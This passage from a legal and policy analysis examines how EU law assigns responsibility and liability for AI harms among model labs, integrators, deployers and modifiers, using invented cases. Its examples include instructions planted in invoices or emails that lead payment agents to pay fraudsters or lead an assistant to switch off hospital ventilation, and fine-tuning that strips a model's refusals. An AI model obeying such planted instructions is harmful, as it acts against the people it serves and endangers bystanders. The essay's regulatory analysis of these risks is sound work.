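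Knowledge matters because a party that knows of a danger can warn others. The laboratory, unlike the hospital, knows how often its model makes fraudulent payments in tests. But if responsibility depended only on what a party actually knew, parties would have a reason not to investigate, so it should also depend on what they could have found out with reasonable effort.

Sharing knowledge may not be enough either. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure duties do not solve the "many-hands problem" with AI agents, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that none of them clearly answers for it. The laboratory can send the Lyon company a long document about the model, and the Lyon company can pass it on to the hospital, without anyone checking whether the finished assistant is safe.

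The fourth test comes from the economic analysis of law. Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In an invented example, criminals plant instructions in invoices that make payment agents send money to the wrong accounts, costing €20 million a year. The laboratory could prevent half of the damage by retraining the model for €3 million. Its 5,000 integrators could prevent 90% by each adding a check for €2,000. If the laboratory and all the integrators act, the checks catch 90% of the fraud that remains after retraining.

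| Who acts | Cost | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | €3 million | €10 million | €7 million |
| Integrators | €10 million | €18 million | €8 million |
| Both | €13 million | €19 million | €6 million |

The laboratory's measure is cheaper, but society gains slightly more if the integrators act. If retraining prevented 60% of the damage instead of 50%, it would be best for the laboratory to act alone, with a net benefit of €9 million. Nobody is likely to know the figures that precisely in advance. The calculation also assumes that all 5,000 integrators add the check, whereas retraining a hosted model protects every customer at once.

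None of the four tests is enough on its own, but they suit different duties. Foreseeability is a good guide to what a provider should assess. Control and cost are better guides to who should prevent the harm, and knowledge is a better guide to who should warn whom.

### The gap below the modifier threshold

The European Commission holds that an original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how modifications above the one-third compute threshold will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and so has to assess them.

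That does not logically follow. A doctor who cannot predict how a patient will react to a large dose of a drug may be no better at predicting the reaction to a small one.

For common modifications, the conclusion still holds, but for different reasons. Article 55 covers risks that stem from the use of a model, with no exception for risks that appear only after someone else has changed it. The Code lists the ease of removing safeguards as a risk source, and the laboratory can measure this by trying to remove them itself.

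The inference is too broad to serve as a general rule. A chemical company might fine-tune the laboratory's model on decades of unpublished experiments, using a ten-thousandth of the original compute, and end up with a model that is far better at designing toxins. The laboratory could foresee that someone might train its model on more chemistry, and could test this with published texts, but it could not foresee the effect of records it has never seen. The chemical company is well below the threshold, so probably nobody had to assess the fine-tuned model. The laboratory's safety margin may cover the extra risk, but the laboratory had to choose that margin without knowing how much risk such data could add.

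The European Commission could close part of this gap without new legislation, because it treats compute only as an indicator of a significant change. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Hacker and Holweg already class jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial modifications. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes another possible test. Under the third draft of the Code, a modified model could count as "safely derived" only if, among other things, the modification did not weaken existing safeguards. A model modified to remove refusals would fail that test, however little compute the modification used. But treating an anonymous person as a provider would achieve little in practice, and the laboratory would still have to expect such people to modify its model.

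Other laws apply to some modifiers, mostly after something has gone wrong:

- A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that retraining counts as substantial only if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it. A bare model posted online is not a high-risk system, so this does not cover the stranger.
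- EU criminal law prohibits distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for cyberattacks, if the person intends others to use them that way. A model that simply no longer refuses anything may not meet that description.
- National courts can award damages against a careless modifier, if the victim can identify the person and prove fault.
- The original provider can enforce any safety terms in its licence, but it first has to find whoever broke them.

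None of these laws requires a third party to assess the danger of a modified copy of the model before posting it. Only the original provider must assess that danger, and only for kinds of modification it could reasonably foresee.

### What industry, researchers and civil society want

Open-source developers have long objected to duties that depend on what strangers do. In 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face and several other organisations asked EU lawmakers to clarify that merely publishing open-source AI components in a public repository would not subject developers to the Act's requirements. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made a related argument in 2024 against a California AI safety bill. He compared AI models to electric motors, which people can put in a blender or a guided bomb, and warned that manufacturers would stop making useful motors if they had to answer for every harmful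 use.

Article 55 requires a provider to assess the harm that foreseeable misuse could cause, which is possible without knowing who will misuse the model. It does not require the provider to police its users or be liable for every misuse. The comparison with motors fails for the most capable models, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws may do most of an attacker's work, while an ordinary motor adds little to what a bomb maker can already do.

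Ng's side still has a serious point about the duty not to release. If a provider withholds its weights because of a few criminals, thousands of harmless users certainly lose something, to prevent an attack that might never have happened. This is a reason to be careful about how much risk counts as unacceptable, but it doesn't excuse the provider from estimating the risk.

The industry submission makes two narrower points. It asks that cloud platforms and model developers be free to agree by contract which of them is the model's provider. The companies do know their own arrangement better than a regulator does, but a large developer could use its bargaining power to pass the duties to a smaller partner that has never seen the training data. The submission also argues that a small company could become a provider by making minor changes that are unlikely to increase the risk materially. This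 argument is reasonable for most ordinary fine-tuning, but plainly wrong for fine-tuning meant to remove safeguards.

Researchers who want duties to stay with developers base their argument on where a model's capabilities come from. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, and that no single application reveals them all. The hospital in Turin sees an IT assistant and has no practical way to discover that the same model can plan a cyberattack.

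Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU, among the twenty jurisdictions, legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Any duties in the other jurisdictions fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. Prohibitions also target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually cannot act until harm has occurred.

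The best reply is that downstream parties know or control things the developer does not, such as whether the hospital's backups work and whether a person approves payments at the Lyon company. Anton Leicht, a critic whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that countries without leading AI developers can achieve most by governing how people deploy models. He may be right about what such countries can enforce, but deployers can manage only the dangers they know about, and they have to learn about a model's hidden capabilities from the developer.

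The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Developers should answer for capabilities and for how durable the safeguards are, while integrators and deployers should answer for tools, permissions and supervision. The harder problem is that not every company fits one of these roles. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles suggest. A cloud company might host the laboratory's model, add its own filter and sell access to the Lyon company, and it may be unclear who should check that the filter works. In December 2025 the European Commission said it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

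Civil society groups are also concerned about people outside the value chain. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Several members of the European Parliament have said the same since the break-ins of summer 2026. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough. The Act may make companies assess such risks, but it does not provide compensation for anyone harmed.

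### Civil liability

The main EU law on compensation will soon be the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It imposes liability without fault, so a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable.

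A laboratory's model would probably count as a component of the Lyon company's assistant, although the text names providers of AI systems and not providers of models. The text also excludes information and "the mere source code of software". A laboratory might argue that published weights are more like source code than a finished program. That argument looks weak because weights directly determine what the running software does, but no court has decided the point.

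Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property is excluded if it is used only for work, and data are excluded if they are used for work at all, even if the owner also uses them privately. The Directive also excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. After the attack in Turin, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not claim for its losses from the shutdown.

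A product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer also controls someone else's component if it agrees to the component's integration, but merely making integration technically possible does not count as agreement. A provider keeps control of a model it hosts, so it could be liable for a defect that appears after release. Its control over a downloaded copy is much weaker, because it can publish an update but cannot install it there.

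**Substantial modification.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk or changes the hazard, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. This definition does not depend on compute, so even a tiny amount of fine-tuning could qualify.

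Under this wording, a provider that foresaw the removal of safeguards, as the Code requires, might find it harder to argue that the person who removed them had made a substantial modification. A court might avoid this result by distinguishing changes the provider expected from changes it only feared.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the Lyon company builds a hobbyist's free model into its assistant, the company, not the hobbyist, can be liable for the model's defects. A laboratory that publishes weights for free to attract paying customers would have trouble using this exemption, because free supply can still be commercial.

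The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, which still appears in the European Parliament's summary. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Italy and Germany, had draft laws. Seven, including France, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands hoped to adopt their laws in the autumn. If Italy misses the deadline, a patient in Turin cannot rely directly on the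 Directive against a private company, although Italian courts must interpret existing law as far as possible in line with it.

The national laws will also differ. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI laboratory might well use this defence for a newly discovered jailbreak, but Finland does not plan to allow it. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it, and Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for this rule. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits that variation.

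For everything the Directive leaves out, victims depend on contracts and national law, where they usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, so it would have helped the hospital too. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

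Some lawmakers want the withdrawn AI liability proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a parliamentary debate in October in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, but her argument is weakened by the Act's lack of rules on compensation. Not everyone in the industry opposes a liability law, since Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

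### Four cases

The following table applies the tests to four situations, assuming that the laboratory's model has systemic risk and that the new liability rules apply.

| Case | What the laboratory must assess | What it can prevent | Who might owe an injured patient damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lyon company adds a dangerous tool | Foreseeable kinds of tool | Some uses, if it hosts the model | Lyon company; laboratory if the model itself was defective |
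| The Lyon company removes human review | How the model behaves without review | Little, except through contracts and access | Lyon company; perhaps the hospital under national law |
| A stranger strips safeguards from downloaded weights | Foreseeable ways to remove them | The release, but not the later change | The attacker; the laboratory's position is uncertain |
| A Boston company sells a product in the EU on a model barred from there | Nothing under EU law, if the exclusion is clear | Further access, if it hosts the model | Boston company or its importer |

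The Lyon company connects its assistant to the hospital's ventilation system, and an instruction hidden in an email makes the assistant switch the ventilation off. The laboratory could foresee that some integrators would connect its model to building controls, so it should have tested such connections in a simulator. But the Lyon company chose to make this connection, knew which system the assistant would control, and could easily have limited it to reading temperatures. On three of the four tests, the Lyon company bears the main responsibility.

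The laboratory's share of responsibility grows if it hosts the model and can see from the requests that the model is operating ventilation systems. It then knows about this use and has some control over it, so it should at least contact the customer. An injured patient could claim against the Lyon company without proving fault. The laboratory could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the assistant and not from the model.

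**No human review.** The Lyon company drops the approval step from its payment agent because customers find it slow, and the hospital pays several fraudulent invoices. The laboratory could easily have foreseen this, so it should have measured how the model behaves without human review and told integrators the result. For high-risk systems, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that model providers should state whether and under what conditions their model is suitable. The same practice would help here, even though paying invoices is not normally a high-risk use.

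If the laboratory warned the Lyon company that the model often paid forged invoices, the company is responsible for ignoring the warning. If the laboratory knew this and didn't tell the company, it shares the responsibility, because the company made its decision without a fact that only the laboratory had.

The hospital has lost money but nobody was hurt, so product liability does not help it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for any company that sells an agent under its own brand. It cites JPMorgan as a company that leaves its agent's losses with the client. The hospital should therefore check its contract before agreeing to let the agent pay without approval.

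**Stripped safeguards.** Of the four cases, this is the one where the laboratory has the most responsibility before release and can do the least afterwards. It could have foreseen the modification, tested how easy it was and kept the weights private. If it tested honestly and the model without safeguards was within the laboratory's limits, it has met its duties under the Code even if a criminal later uses the modified copy. If it relied on refusals that a few hours of fine-tuning could remove, it failed when it decided to release the model, even though someone else did the fine-tuning.

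It is much less certain that the laboratory would owe the patients anything. They would have to show that the original model was defective, perhaps because people could remove its safeguards too easily. The laboratory would answer that a user can't expect a downloadable model to resist someone who deliberately retrains it, and that the stranger made a different product. But if a court did find the original model defective, the laboratory could not reduce what it owes the patients because a criminal also contributed to the damage. The stranger probably escapes product liability because they posted the copy as a hobby, and would be liable only under national fault rules.

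**A model barred from the EU.** The laboratory's contracts clearly prohibit any use of a model in the EU, but the Boston company sells the hospital an app built on it and so becomes the provider of both the model and the app. The company knew about the exclusion and could have prevented the problem by not selling in the EU, so both control and the cost of prevention favour holding it responsible.

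However, the Boston company lacks the knowledge to assess a model's systemic risks properly if it has never seen the training data or tested a version without safeguards. Unless the laboratory helps, the rule effectively bans the company from selling the app in the EU. That result is sensible if the company complies, but if it sells the app anyway, Article 55 places the duty to assess on a company that has no means of doing so.

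The exclusion also has to be complete. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but this restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain them. A company in Boston could therefore build such a product and sell it to people in Turin. Because the licence allows this, Meta would probably still be the provider under the guidelines.

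The guidelines do not cover the case where a laboratory finds out about forbidden sales and keeps collecting its fees. The exclusion would then be hard to call "clear and unequivocal", so a laboratory that wants to rely on it should cut off the customer. The exclusion also does not settle who owes damages. An injured patient could claim against the Boston company or, because that company is outside the EU, against its importer. The patient could also try to sue the laboratory as the manufacturer of a defective component, but the laboratory would reply that it never placed the model on the EU market.
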